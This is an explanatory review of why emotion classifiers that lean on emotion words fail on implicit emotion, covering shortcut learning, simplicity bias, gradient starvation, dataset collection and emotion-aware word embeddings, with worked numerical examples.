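# Why language models that rely on emotion words fail at implicit emotion, and what this shows about shortcut learning

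## What are implicit emotion and shortcut learning?

Emotion classification is the task of assigning a piece of text, such as a tweet or forum post, one or more labels from a fixed list of emotions, such as anger, fear and joy. Researchers use programs that do this to track fear during a pandemic, for instance, or to detect sadness in clinical text. Many of these programs depend heavily on emotion words, which are words that name a feeling or that people associate with one ("furious", "grief"). Implicit emotion is emotion that a text conveys without any such word, and the programs tend to be less accurate on it. This is an example of shortcut learning, in which a program learns a rule that works on data like its training data but fails on other data.

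"Since my wife left I have been full of grief" and "Since my wife left I still lay the table for two" describe the same loss, and most readers would call both sentences sad. The simplest kind of classifier looks up each word of a text in an emotion lexicon, a list that links words to emotions, and counts the matches for each emotion. If the lexicon links "grief" to sadness and has no entry for any of the other words, the first sentence scores one point for sadness and the second scores zero for every emotion.

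The NRC Emotion Lexicon, or EmoLex, covers about 14,000 English words and eight emotions. In *AIPsy-Affect*, Keeman (2026) tested it on 192 short stories that evoke an emotion without naming it, each paired with a neutral version. In one story, a father finds his daughter's college fund empty and his brother's signature on the withdrawal form. In the neutral version, the fund has grown by four percent. EmoLex emotion words were slightly less frequent in the emotional stories (0.060) than in the neutral ones (0.071). VADER, a tool that uses a word list to score text from negative to positive, did separate the two sets, but through words like "death" and "died". Its median scores were also backwards, slightly positive for the stories of rage and grief and clearly negative for the stories of amazement.

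### Explicit, implicit and misleading text

*Hard Emotion Test Evaluation Sets for Language Models* (Sosea and Caragea, 2025) sorts texts into three kinds by comparing each text's words with the emotion human annotators assigned to it.

- Explicit text contains an emotion word that matches the label. "I am happy", with the label joy, is explicit.
- Implicit text contains no emotion word. Their example is "Not sure what will happen to me when I get home", with the label fear.
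- Misleading text contains an emotion word that points to a different emotion: "amazing, I love when the rules change just before the deadline", with the label anger.

The three kinds differ in wording, and any of them can describe the same event. Sosea and Caragea's annotators reworded a post by someone whose wife had left and who had relapsed after seven years clean. The original includes the word "broken". The fourth version describes the relapse only as going back to "my old habits", and a trained classifier's confidence in sadness drops from 0.78 to 0.23.

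Implicit text is harder to separate from explicit text than its definition suggests. Sosea and Caragea define it as text without emotional lexical cues, but they identify emotion words with EmoLex, so in practice the class depends on what that list contains. Lexical cues are a broader category than emotion words, because they include any word or word fragment whose presence alone shifts a model's prediction. Klinger, De Clercq and colleagues (2018), in *IEST*, discuss the phrase "when my child was born", which has no emotion word, though "child" and "born" are arguably pleasant words themselves. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) raises the same point about a story written to convey desperation without the word. Its hero faces arrest, has no job and has lost his wife, and the story is full of words that commonly occur near "desperate". Removing the emotion words therefore does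 not remove every lexical cue, and a classifier that does well on implicit text may still be relying on vocabulary.

Implicit emotion is easy to confuse with sarcasm and with deliberately hidden emotion. A sarcastic speaker means something other than the literal words and expects the listener to notice. Sarcasm often produces misleading text, as in the complaint about the deadline, but plenty of misleading text is sincere, such as "I loved that house, and now it is ash." The writer who still lays the table for two is not being sarcastic either, because they mean every word literally. Someone who answers "I'm fine" after a bereavement is trying to hide an emotion from the listener, and the words may hold no evidence of it. Implicit text, in the sense that matters for classification, does hold evidence of the emotion, in the situation it describes.

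### The classification task

The list of labels usually comes from psychology. Klinger (2023), in *Where are We in Event-centric Emotion Analysis?*, traces most of the lists to two psychologists, Paul Ekman and Robert Plutchik. Ekman's basic emotions, as the field commonly uses them, are joy, anger, disgust, fear, sadness and surprise. Plutchik's add anticipation and trust. Some collections have many more labels. *GoEmotions* (Demszky et al., 2020), a set of Reddit comments, has 27 emotions plus a neutral label, and a comment can have several labels.

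The same emotion label can mean different things in different collections of labelled text. In *Fear Is Not Always Fear*, Öhman and Koufakou (2026) trained one network with a separate output for each of three collections and ran all three outputs on the same texts. On 2,765 social media posts, the output trained on BRIGHTER marked 70.8% as fearful, while the output trained on GoEmotions marked 7.6%. The two ranked the posts in nearly the same order (a rank correlation of 0.897), so most of that gap comes from different thresholds for marking a post as fearful. The outputs agreed less on surprise, where those trained on two of the collections correlated at only 0.329 on the same posts. When a classifier does badly on a new collection, a different meaning of "surprise" may therefore explain some or all of the failure, rather than a shortage of emotion words.

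An emotion label can also describe different people's emotions: the writer's, a reader's, or those of a person in the text. The right choice depends on the use. For a news headline, the reader's reaction matters most, while for a novel, the characters' emotions do. The choice often makes little difference when the emotion is explicit, but it can change the label when the emotion is implicit. Klinger describes an experiment by Troiano and colleagues in which people wrote about an event that had caused them a particular emotion, and other people then guessed the emotion. Most readers thought "I put together a funeral service for my Aunt" was sad, but the writer had felt proud. A classifier that answers "sadness" here is right about most readers and wrong about the writer, and better language skills would not show which of the two emotions the dataset is meant to label.

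Researchers in this field mostly report macro-F1, the plain average of a classifier's F1 scores for each emotion. F1 combines precision and recall. For joy, precision is the fraction of the texts a classifier labels "joy" that are joyful, and recall is the fraction of the joyful texts that it finds. F1 is their harmonic mean, 2PR/(P + R), which is high only if both are high. For example, Klinger and colleagues ran a contest in 2018 on guessing the emotion of tweets, with 5,246 joy tweets in the test set. Their simple baseline system labeled 5,396 tweets "joy", 3,698 of them correctly. Its precision was 3,698/5,396, or 0.685, and its recall was 3,698/5,246, or 0.705, which gives an F1 of 0.695. Its F1 scores for the other five emotions were 0.63 (fear), 0.62 (disgust), 0.57 (surprise), 0.56 (sadness) and 0.52 (anger), so its macro-F1 was 0.60.

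Macro-F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores for each emotion, so it gives a rare emotion as much weight as a common one. If a classifier labels every text "joy" in a set of 90 joyful and 10 fearful texts, its accuracy is 90%. Its F1 is 0.95 for joy and zero for fear, so its macro-F1 is 0.47, which better reflects its ability.

### From word vectors to large language models

Modern classifiers rarely start from a lexicon. They start from numbers that a computer has learned from large amounts of unlabelled text.

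A static word embedding assigns each word one fixed list of numbers, called a vector, based on the words that tend to occur around it. The word "blue" therefore has the same vector in "blue paint" and "feeling blue". Words that tend to appear near the same words get similar vectors. Two well-known methods are word2vec and GloVe. For example, *EmotiKLUE at IEST 2018* (Proisl, Heinrich and colleagues, 2018) used word2vec on 114 million tweets to give every word that occurred at least five times a vector of 100 or 300 numbers.

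A contextual encoder, such as BERT or RoBERTa, removes that limitation. It is a neural network that computes each word's vector from the whole sentence, so the two uses of "blue" get different vectors. In a stage called pretraining, developers hide words in ordinary text and train the network to predict them. The base version of RoBERTa has about 125 million adjustable numbers, called parameters.

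In the second stage, fine-tuning, researchers train the pretrained network further on labelled examples of one task, such as a few thousand comments tagged with emotions. These examples are far fewer than those in the pretraining text, but they determine which of the network's many features most affect its answers.

Large language models are bigger networks, often with many billions of parameters, that learn mainly by predicting the next word. A user can describe a task in a prompt, with a few worked examples or none, instead of fine-tuning the model. Du, He and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcut Learning of Large Language Models in Natural Language Understanding*, count BERT as a large language model, whereas Sosea and Caragea call it a small one and reserve "large" for systems like ChatGPT. The narrower usage is now more natural.

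### Shortcuts and inductive bias

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gave the standard account of shortcuts. It narrows down the decision rules that a learner could adopt for a task with three successive tests: whether a rule fits the training examples, whether it also works on new examples of the same sort, and whether it keeps working when conditions change in ways that a person would consider irrelevant. A shortcut passes the first two tests but fails the third, while the rule that the designers had in mind, which the paper calls the intended solution, passes all three.

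Their toy example uses pictures of stars and moons. In the training pictures, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three features would separate the stars from the moons: shape, number of white pixels (the moons are smaller), and position. A plain three-layer network learned position. It did very well on new pictures with the same layout, but did no better than chance once position no longer predicted the shape.

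Whether a test can reveal a shortcut depends on how the test set is made. Researchers ordinarily shuffle one collection of examples, train on most of it and test on the rest. Training and test data then follow the same probability distribution over inputs X and labels Y, which Du and colleagues write as P_train(X, Y) = P_test(X, Y). Such a test is usually called i.i.d., for "independent and identically distributed". In an out-of-distribution, or shifted, test, the two distributions differ. An i.i.d. test cannot distinguish a shortcut from the intended solution, because whatever made the shortcut work in training is also present in the test data. Proisl and colleagues mention an emotion classifier that reached F1 scores above 99%. Its developers had collected tweets by searching for the names of the emotions, and had left those names in the text. The classifier could have reached that score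 either by recognizing emotion or by matching seven keywords.

Emotion datasets offer this kind of shortcut even when their examples weren't collected by keyword search. In GoEmotions, "thanks" appears with gratitude and "lol" with amusement far more often than chance would predict, and annotators also tend to agree most on the emotions that have such words. The obvious shifted test is to remove these words or put them in examples where they suggest the wrong label. A spurious correlation is a link that holds in a dataset but not in the task the dataset stands for. Whether the link between "furious" and anger is spurious is more debatable than in the case of a star's position.

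Geirhos and colleagues argue that a shifted test is fair only under certain conditions, one of which is that it has a well-defined intended solution. This condition is demanding for emotion, because removing "grief" from a sentence may also remove the sadness. We then can't infer from a wrong answer whether the model used a shortcut. People must still be able to recover the emotion from the remaining text.

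Inductive bias is whatever makes a learner prefer one rule over others that fit the training data equally well. Suppose every angry text in a collection describes a deliberate wrong and also contains "furious" or "angry". The rules "someone was wronged" and "one of these words is present" then get the same score, and inductive bias determines which one the network learns. Geirhos and colleagues list four things that shape it: the architecture of the network, the training data, the loss function (the measure of error that training reduces) and the optimisation procedure. Architecture alone can rule out a shortcut. For example, a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters all over a picture, could not have taken the position shortcut with the stars and moons. Including the training data stretches the term a little, since the rules tie only once the data are fixed, but changing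 the examples is one way to change which rule the network learns.

### Early recognition of the problem

Emotion researchers noticed this problem well before the term "shortcut learning" became common. In *Detecting implicit expressions of emotion in text* (2012), Balahur, Hermida and Montoyo observed that most existing methods worked at the level of words and could mostly detect only explicit expressions of emotion. They argued that people often convey a feeling by describing a real-life situation, and that readers use common sense to recognise the feeling. In a companion paper, *Extending the EmotiNet Knowledge Base*, Balahur and Hermida illustrate this with two sentences that differ only in their object: "The man killed the mosquito" and "The man killed his wife."

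To address this, they built EmotiNet, a database of situations and the emotions those situations trigger. They based it on appraisal theory, which holds that emotions follow from how a person evaluates an event. EmotiNet stores a situation as a chain of actions, each with an actor, an object and an emotional reaction. For example, it splits "I failed my exam because I did not study enough" into failing the exam, which triggers anger, and not studying enough, which triggers guilt, and it labels the whole situation as guilt. To classify a new text, the system breaks it into a similar chain and looks for the closest match.

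In the companion paper, Balahur and Hermida used 1,081 reports about family life from ISEAR, a collection in which people describe occasions when they felt one of seven emotions. They built EmotiNet's core from 175 of these reports. Its best configuration, which added verbs and emotion words from other resources, reached an average F1 of 0.45. Two other methods trained on the same 175 reports did much worse. A classifier that compared the wording of whole reports averaged about 0.25, and one that used only words from two emotion lexicons averaged about 0.24. When trained on nine-tenths of the full collection, the first classifier also reached 0.45, while the lexicon classifier reached only about 0.36.

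So the evidence for common sense was limited. EmotiNet needed far fewer examples, but it did not beat a word-based method that had plenty. Even this result probably overstates how well EmotiNet worked. The counts behind its final scores add up to 1,079 reports, nearly the whole collection, which suggests that the test included the reports used to build it. The texts also contained some emotion words. One of the two lexicons matched 781 of their roughly 29,000 words, or about two for every three reports. The lexicon method's poor result is easier to trust, because the method still did poorly with the larger training set.

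In 2018, Klinger and colleagues applied the argument to trained classifiers in general. They presumed that most classifiers rely on emotion words wherever these appear, so nothing in training forces them to learn what a subtler description implies.

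## Why does training favour a few emotion words?

Training adjusts a classifier to reduce its average error over the training examples. Relying on emotion words reduces that error quickly because they are common and mean much the same whatever the topic. "Happy" suggests joy in a text about an exam, a wedding or the weather. Descriptions of events are harder to learn from because the evidence often lies in combinations of words, most of which are rare. For example, "passed" suggests joy when said of a driving test but grief when said of a grandfather.

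### A worked example

Suppose a training set has 1,000 texts, half joyful and half sad, and 80% of them contain an emotion word that matches the label. A classifier that uses only these words labels those texts correctly and guesses on the rest, so its accuracy on similar data is 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5, or 90%. On implicit texts, which have no emotion word, its accuracy is 50%. Learning which emotions events suggest could raise overall accuracy by at most ten percentage points, and any one event would add almost nothing. If "passed my driving test" appears in five of the 1,000 texts, and only one of those lacks an emotion word, learning the phrase raises expected accuracy by 0.05 percentage points.

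Training widens the gap, as a simple classifier shows. The classifier gives each word or phrase a weight, which starts at zero, and adds up the weights of those in a text to get a score s. The probability of joy is p = 1/(1 + e^(−s)). Logistic loss, the usual measure of error, is −log p for a joyful text. The size of its slope with respect to s is 1 − p, called here the text's error signal. This signal is 0.5 when the classifier is guessing and shrinks towards zero as the classifier becomes confident of the right answer. At each step, a weight changes in proportion to the total error signal from the texts that contain its word or phrase.

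Say that "happy" appears in 200 joyful texts, including four of the five about driving tests. Its total signal at the start is 200 × 0.5 = 100, while the phrase's is only 5 × 0.5 = 2.5. The phrase then loses most of even that as the weight of "happy" grows (ignoring the phrase's own small weight):

| Weight of "happy" | Error signal from each explicit text | Total signal for the phrase |
|---|---|---|
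| 0 | 0.50 | 2.5 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 1.6 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.7 |

By the time the weight of "happy" reaches 3, the phrase's weight is about 0.11. The model then gives a text with the phrase but no emotion word a 53% probability of joy. If none of the five texts about driving tests had contained "happy", the phrase's weight would have reached about 0.26 in the same time. So the phrase lags behind "happy" mostly because it is rarer, but the fading error signal also cuts its weight by more than half.

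The one implicit text still contributes nearly 0.5 to the signal, though, so the phrase's weight keeps rising. It would eventually reach 3 too, but that would take well over a hundred times as much training, and developers normally stop long before then.

### Simplicity bias

The worked example gives the whole phrase its own weight, but a neural network usually has to build a feature for the phrase out of separate words. This puts event descriptions at a further disadvantage, because ordinary training tends to produce networks that rely on the simplest features that work, a tendency called simplicity bias.

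In the artificial data used in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020), a feature counts as simpler if its decision boundary needs fewer straight pieces. The boundary needs one piece if high values mean one class and low values the other, and two if one class lies in the middle and the other on both sides.

They proved a theorem about data with a one-cut feature and a two-cut feature, each of which predicts the label perfectly, while all the other inputs are noise. The theorem assumes a network with one hidden layer, small random starting weights, a large training set, and hinge loss, an error measure that ignores examples the network already gets right by a set margin. After a few steps of training, the network is almost always right on new data but depends almost entirely on the one-cut feature. The weights on the two-cut feature barely move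 from their random starting values.

Their experiments covered larger networks and harder features. To find out which features a trained network used, they shuffled a feature's values across examples. Shuffling the simplest feature reduced the networks' performance to chance, while shuffling all the others had no effect, even when there were 249 of them. When the simple feature was missing from the training data, the networks learned the complex ones perfectly.

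One of these experiments closely resembles the emotion example. The simple feature was uninformative in 10% of cases, so a network that used only that feature could reach just 95% accuracy, while any one of the complex features allowed 100%. The networks still relied only on the simple feature and scored about 95% on new data. They scored between 98% and 99.9% on the training data, so they must have fitted many of the uninformative cases in a way that did not carry over. *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2025) similarly reports that when networks are trained on data with a shortcut, a small set of neurons memorises the exceptions, which gives high accuracy on them in training and poor accuracy in testing. An emotion classifier could fit its implicit training texts in the same way, through names or odd spellings, without learning anything about the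 events they describe.

This notion of simplicity explains why classifiers neglect combinations of words. "Killed" and "wife" together mean something that neither means alone, so a classifier can't just add up their separate weights. Simplicity doesn't explain why classifiers also neglect single words like "funeral", which are as simple as "grief" but rarer. There is also no agreed way to list the features of a real text. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) say in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* that earlier work used semi-artificial images because "feature" has no general definition and features are easier to define in such images.

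*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) offers a more recent theory that accounts for the amount of data. It treats learning as a search for the shortest description of the training labels. The total length is L(p) − Σ log₂ p(y|x), where L(p) is the number of bits needed to describe the rule and the second term is the number needed to record the labels, given the rule's predictions. In the worked example, the emotion-word rule leaves one bit to record for each implicit text, or 0.2 bits per text on average. A perfect rule about events would leave none, but would take longer to describe. If its description were 10,000 bits longer, it would give a shorter total only beyond 50,000 texts.

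Marty and colleagues tested the theory on coloured images of digits, where colour was an easy but unreliable clue and shape was the real one. As the theory predicted, their networks moved from colour to shape as the training set grew. For emotion, the saving depends on how many training texts are implicit, so a larger collection with hardly any of them would help little. Pretraining matters too, because a network that has already learned something about events needs fewer extra bits.

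### Gradient starvation

The fading error signal in the worked example is a case of gradient starvation. A gradient is the set of slopes that determines how training changes each weight. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term for a simple case in which one feature is present in every example of a class and another in only some of them. The frequent feature reduces the gradient for the less frequent one, so the network learns the less frequent one more slowly. In the worked example, "happy" roughly corresponds to the frequent feature and the driving test to the less frequent one.

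Pezeshki and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, developed a more general theory. They give each feature i a strength s_i, which is higher when the feature is more prominent in the data and agrees with the labels more consistently. The trained network's response to feature j is z_j*. Feature i starves feature j if

dz_j*/d(s_i²) < 0,

which means that making feature i stronger leaves the trained network less responsive to feature j. They proved that this happens to the weaker of two features if the network's training couples them, so that learning one affects learning the other. The proof covers two classes and a very wide network whose output changes almost linearly with its weights throughout training. It also assumes logistic loss, a penalty on large weights and only a slight coupling between the features.

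*Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) points out that this result does not fully match its name, because the theorem compares finished networks and does not explicitly show gradients shrinking during training. It also notes evidence that methods that do not use gradients tend to find simple solutions too, perhaps because far more settings of a network's weights produce a simple rule than a complex one. In that case, starvation would be only part of the explanation.

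Pezeshki and colleagues' experiments support the mechanism, because changing it changed the result. Their method, spectral decoupling, replaces the penalty on large weights with a penalty on large scores. In the worked example, this would stop explicit texts from reaching such high scores, so the model would keep learning about the driving-test phrase from them. The researchers tested the method on coloured digits whose colour usually matched the label in the training data and usually contradicted it in the test data. With ordinary training, accuracy was 91.1% on the training data and 23.7% on the test data. With spectral decoupling, test accuracy was 68.4%, out of a possible 75% because a quarter of the labels were deliberately wrong. The network still learned colour, but also learned shape. The test figures are somewhat inflated because the researchers used the test data to choose their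 settings.

They also note that starvation can help when the strongest features stay reliable, because ignoring the weaker ones protects a network from overfitting (learning accidents of the training data). An emotion classifier used only on explicit text may work just as well if it relies on emotion words.

### Do these results apply to fine-tuned transformers?

BERT, RoBERTa and today's large language models are transformers, networks that use a mechanism called attention to combine information from different words. None of the proofs above covers a pretrained transformer fine-tuned on a few thousand texts. The evidence for transformers is more recent and more mixed.

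Language models seem to learn simple patterns first. In *A distributional simplicity bias in the learning dynamics of transformers*, Rende, Gerace and colleagues (2024) trained a small BERT-like network to fill in missing words in Wikipedia articles. They tested it on artificial versions of the text that preserved only relations among a limited number of words at a time. Its error on the simplest versions stopped falling after about 60 passes through the training data, while its error on versions with more complex relations kept falling. So in pretraining, the network learned the more complex patterns too, but later.

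Fine-tuning gives models less time to learn harder features. Du and colleagues report that models pick up easy, unreliable features early in fine-tuning, and that longer training can make them considerably more robust. But *GoEmotions* reports that BERT needed at least four passes through the data and began to overfit with more. Du and colleagues also describe studies in which BERT-based models concentrated on the most frequent words and learned little from rare ones. Larger models were less prone to shortcuts.

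Two papers from 2026 apply gradient starvation to transformers directly, but neither settles whether it explains why training favours emotion words. *Syntax vs. Semantics* (2026) argues that training makes faster progress on grammar than on meaning. Near a solution, the gradient in each direction is proportional to how sharply the error curves in that direction, so directions with high curvature dominate. The paper assumes that grammatical directions have much higher curvature and supports this with measurements. Its conclusion follows almost immediately from that assumption. But the argument compares grammar with meaning, and "happy" and "passed my driving test" both carry meaning, so it doesn't directly explain why a model would favour one over the other. *Supervised Fine-Tuning Needs to Unlock the Potential of Token Priority* (2026) argues that common, easy words dominate most of a large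 language model's training before it learns the rare, informative ones. It describes the easy words as having much larger gradients, but this can only hold early in training, because a word with almost no error left has almost no gradient.

Once the classifier in the worked example has learned its emotion words, the 800 explicit texts produce a total signal of about 38 and the 200 implicit ones about 100, so the neglected texts now dominate training. This is the best reason to doubt that starvation is permanent. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) proves something similar for a simplified model with a shortcut. Where learning slows for both groups, it slows more for examples that fit the shortcut than for comparable ones that don't.

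In *When Data Imbalance Helps*, Chou and Hoang (2026) found that this can free a transformer from a shortcut altogether. They trained networks to classify the sum of five whole numbers as odd or even, where the shortcut was to use only the largest number. When the shortcut gave the right answer in 90% of training examples, 23 of 30 two-layer networks with two attention units per layer learned the real rule perfectly. When it was right only half the time, and so was useless, none did. By the end of training with the 90% shortcut, the examples where it failed were producing roughly 9 to 17 times as much gradient as the others. One-layer networks got stuck on the shortcut, and only one of 60 escaped it at the 90% setting.

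This way of escaping the shortcut is probably less reliable for emotion classifiers. In Chou and Hoang's task, every exception supports the same short rule, so the training signals from the exceptions add up. Implicit texts about a driving test, an empty college fund and a table laid for two each require a classifier to learn something different, with few examples to learn it from. Chou and Hoang's networks also had 15,000 passes through the data, compared with about four for GoEmotions. A pretrained encoder may narrow this difference if it already represents related events similarly.

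The training algorithm also affects how far the older results apply. Much of the theory concerns plain gradient descent, but researchers usually fine-tune language models with Adam or its variant AdamW, which adjust the step size separately for each weight, so a model can still learn a feature whose gradient is small. In *The Rich and the Simple*, Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues (2025) proved that a two-layer network trained on artificial data uses only the simple feature under gradient descent, but uses both features under a simplified form of Adam. In their experiments, Adam also improved accuracy on the hardest groups of examples in two text datasets, MultiNLI and CivilComments.

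But Adam does not remove the bias. On images that combined a digit with a car or truck, where the digit was the shortcut, Adam raised accuracy on the worst group from 0.8% to only 14.2%. Pezeshki and colleagues had found that switching to Adam made no difference in their simplest example. So the theory for gradient descent probably overstates the problem for language models, but nobody has measured by how much for emotion.

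A direct way to test whether a fine-tuned transformer relies on a word is to remove the word and check whether the prediction changes. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) applied this kind of test to suspicious patterns proposed by a language model, using edits meant to leave the correct label unchanged. It began with MultiNLI, where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Although trained on the same examples, BERT depended on nine of the ten patterns tested and RoBERTa on only six. A strong link between a word and a label in the data therefore doesn't prove that a particular model uses that link.

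On two collections of film reviews labelled positive or negative, they found no such dependence. This may not conflict with the account given here, even though judging a review resembles judging an emotion, because they looked for patterns that were not logically necessary for the task, and words like "wonderful" may not have qualified. Their result suggests that the models did not rely on the incidental shortcuts tested, but it doesn't show how much the models relied on opinion words.

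### How datasets concentrate emotion words

The worked example assumed that 80% of texts contain a matching emotion word. *Semi-supervised emotion lexicon expansion with label propagation and specialized word embeddings* (2017) reports figures for the Hashtag Emotion Corpus, a set of 21,051 tweets labelled with Ekman's six emotions. The average tweet contains 1.09 words that EmoLex links to one of these emotions, and about a third of the tweets contain none. So at most about two-thirds of the tweets contain a word that matches their label, and probably fewer. At that upper limit, and with only two emotions as in the worked example, a rule based on emotion words would score about 83%.

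The same figures show why a classifier might learn only a few of these words. EmoLex links 3,462 words to the six emotions, but only 1,545 of them appear in the corpus, about 15 times each on average. Many emotion words are therefore nearly as rare as the driving-test phrase, and only the common ones have the advantages described above.

How researchers collect texts can raise the share of explicit ones. Labelling by hand is slow, so many researchers have used hashtags as labels. *PlusEmo2Vec at SemEval-2018 Task 1* (2018) describes a collection of 1.9 million tweets built this way. The method starts from a psychologist's list of emotion words, adds variants of each word, and searches for tweets with one of them as a hashtag. A filter can keep only tweets that end with the hashtag, because a hashtag there is more likely to describe the whole message. If the hashtag stays in the text, every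 example is explicit because it contains an emotion word. Searching by keyword can also tie emotions to particular topics, a separate bias that *Topic Bias in Emotion Classification* (2023) examines.

This method can also produce implicit texts if the hashtag is removed, because someone who ends a tweet with "#sad" may not name the feeling anywhere else. That may explain why a third of the Hashtag Emotion Corpus has no emotion word. Collections vary a good deal in how explicit they are. *CEFER* (2022) tested a classifier on three standard sets of tweets and describes two of them, including the 7,097-tweet Emotion Intensity Dataset, as containing words that express the writer's feelings explicitly.

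Human labelling can also favour explicit emotion words. The GoEmotions annotators saw each Reddit comment without its author or the forum it came from. They were told to choose only emotions they were reasonably confident about, and "neutral" if they were not certain of any. Before training BERT, the researchers also dropped any emotion label that only one annotator had given a comment. These rules are sensible, but "I'm so grateful" is more likely to keep its emotion label than a comment whose emotion depends on what happened earlier in the thread. Labelling an implicit comment "neutral" does more harm than leaving it out, because it trains the classifier to ignore the event the comment describes.

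Annotators can notice events when the task requires it. In *Annotation of Emotion Carriers in Personal Narratives* (2020), they marked the parts of a personal story that conveyed its emotion, choosing emotion words like "proud" and "hopeless" but also "scholarship", "education" and "dance". Among the words they rarely marked, content words like these outnumbered emotion words. This supports the assumption that evidence from events is spread across many infrequent words, though a few content words, including "internship", were among those marked most often.

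In GoEmotions, BERT also tended to do better on emotions that were strongly linked to particular words. The paper scores the link between each word and emotion, and any score above 3 is highly significant. "Thanks" scored 75 for gratitude and "lol" scored 66 for amusement, while the top word for grief, "died", scored only 6. BERT's F1 was 0.86 for gratitude, 0.80 for amusement and zero for grief. Across all 27 emotions, the top word's score and BERT's F1 have a correlation of 0.86.

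Some of that correlation comes from the number of examples, since a common emotion gives BERT more to learn from and also raises the word scores. Grief is the rarest emotion in the collection. But frequency can't explain everything, because BERT's F1 is only 0.34 for annoyance, which is common, and 0.60 for fear, which is fairly rare. The top words for the two emotions have similar scores, 14 for "annoying" and 16 for "scared" and "afraid", but the fear words reach theirs with far fewer comments, which makes them more dependable cues. The annotators also agreed more about fear, so part of BERT's difficulty with annoyance may come from the labels.

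## What do pretrained word vectors and encoders know about emotion?

A classifier built on pretrained vectors doesn't have to learn everything about emotion from its labelled examples. If the vectors already group similar events together, a few training texts about losing a job might also teach the classifier something about losing a home. How much this helps depends on what the vectors contain and whether fine-tuning uses it.

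### Why opposite emotions have similar vectors

Word2vec and GloVe learn a word's vector from the words around it, and words for opposite emotions tend to appear in the same contexts. "I was so ___ when I heard the news" works equally well with "happy" and "sad". Both words also follow "feel" and "very" and appear in texts about weddings, exams and families, so training gives them similar vectors.

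*Emotional Embeddings* (Seyeditabari, Tabari and colleagues, 2019) measured the cosine similarity of these vectors for about 140 emotion words that psychologists had sorted into six families, including joy, sadness, anger and fear. Cosine similarity is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. With word2vec, a joy word and a sadness word had an average similarity of 0.32, compared with 0.45 for two words from the same family. With fastText, a related method that also uses parts of words, the averages were closer, at 0.38 and 0.44.

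They then adjusted the vectors to fit EmoLex. For each word that EmoLex links to an emotion, the adjustment pulls the word's vector towards the name of that emotion and pushes it away from the name of the opposite emotion in Plutchik's scheme. For example, it moves "abduction" towards "sadness" and away from "joy". If d is cosine distance (1 minus the similarity), the adjustment minimises

Σ d(word, emotion) + Σ max(0, 1 − d(word, opposite)) + Σ |d_after − d_before|,

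where the last sum covers pairs of words that started close together and keeps the rest of the space roughly in place. The second term reaches zero when a word's similarity to the opposite emotion reaches zero, so the method makes opposites unrelated but doesn't make them point in opposite directions.

| Vectors | Same family, before → after | Anger and fear, before → after | Joy and sadness, before → after |
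|---|---|---|---|
| fastText | 0.44 → 0.50 | 0.33 → 0.12 | 0.38 → 0.17 |
| word2vec | 0.45 → 0.51 | 0.31 → 0.09 | 0.32 → 0.16 |
| Numberbatch | 0.47 → 0.57 | 0.19 → 0.05 | 0.23 → 0.10 |
| GloVe | 0.38 → 0.49 | 0.19 → 0.04 | 0.23 → 0.11 |

Numberbatch combines word2vec and GloVe with a database of common-sense facts, yet it started with the same similarity between opposites as GloVe.

These improvements are partly a result of how the vectors were adjusted, because the test words include "joy", "sadness", "anger" and "fear", the same names that the adjustment moves other words towards or away from. A similarity near zero between "anger" and "fear" is also not obviously better. They are opposites only in Plutchik's scheme, both are unpleasant, and a single event can cause both. Seyeditabari and colleagues did not test whether the adjusted vectors help a classifier.

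Khosla, Chhaya and Chawla (2018) did run such tests in *Aff2Vec*, using a different kind of lexicon. It rates 13,915 words from 1 to 9 on valence (how pleasant the word is), arousal (how exciting) and dominance (how much in control it makes a person feel). In the simplest version of Aff2Vec, they attached these three ratings to each word's vector, rescaled the result and compressed it to the vector's original length. Words missing from the lexicon got a neutral rating of 5 on all three.

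In the original GloVe vectors, "disappointed" was close to "delighted", and "bad" was among the five nearest neighbours of "good". On average, 23% of a word's ten nearest neighbours had the opposite valence. Adding the ratings cut this to 16% and removed "bad" from the neighbours of "good".

Classifiers benefited much less. Accuracy at classifying film reviews as positive or negative rose from 83.1% to 84.3% with GloVe, and from 83.3% to 83.4% with word2vec. Khosla and colleagues also predicted how strongly tweets expressed four emotions. With GloVe, the correlation with human ratings rose by about 0.005 for fear, 0.004 for joy and 0.003 for sadness, and fell slightly for anger.

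One likely reason is that cosine similarity uses all of a vector's numbers, often 300, while a classifier can learn to rely on the few that separate "happy" from "sad". Wu and Jiang (2019), in *Disentangling Latent Emotions of Word Embeddings on Complex Emotional Narratives*, found evidence of this in GloVe. They trained a simple model to follow how positive or negative speakers sounded as they told emotional stories, and most of the 300 numbers mattered little. The two most important ones were enough to separate a sample of positive words from a sample of negative ones. Each sample held the 19 words that affected the model most, so ordinary words would separate less cleanly. Still, GloVe clearly contains a good deal of information about emotion words, which makes them an easy cue for a classifier to learn.

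Better vectors for emotion words hardly help with implicit text. Seyeditabari and colleagues adjust the vectors of words in EmoLex, and a text that counts as implicit by that list contains none of those words. At most, the vectors of some of its words shift slightly because they are close to one that was adjusted. Aff2Vec uses a broader lexicon that rates even "grandmother" and "cheesecake" as pleasant, so it could help a little with texts that mention many pleasant or unpleasant things. But "wife" gets the same rating whether the wife in the text has come home or left, and no rating of "table" or "two" would show that someone who lays the table for two is grieving.

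### What averaging loses

The simplest way to turn word vectors into a vector for a whole text is to average them. Averaging ignores word order, so "The bully beat my son" and "My son beat the bully" get the same vector, although a parent would probably be angry about the first and proud of the second. Max pooling, which keeps the largest value at each position in the vectors, also ignores word order. A classifier that receives only the pooled vector must give both sentences the same label, however much training data it has.

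This limitation can easily go unnoticed when texts are explicit. Khosla and colleagues classified film reviews with a deep averaging network, which first averages the word vectors and so discards word order. It was still right more than 80% of the time.

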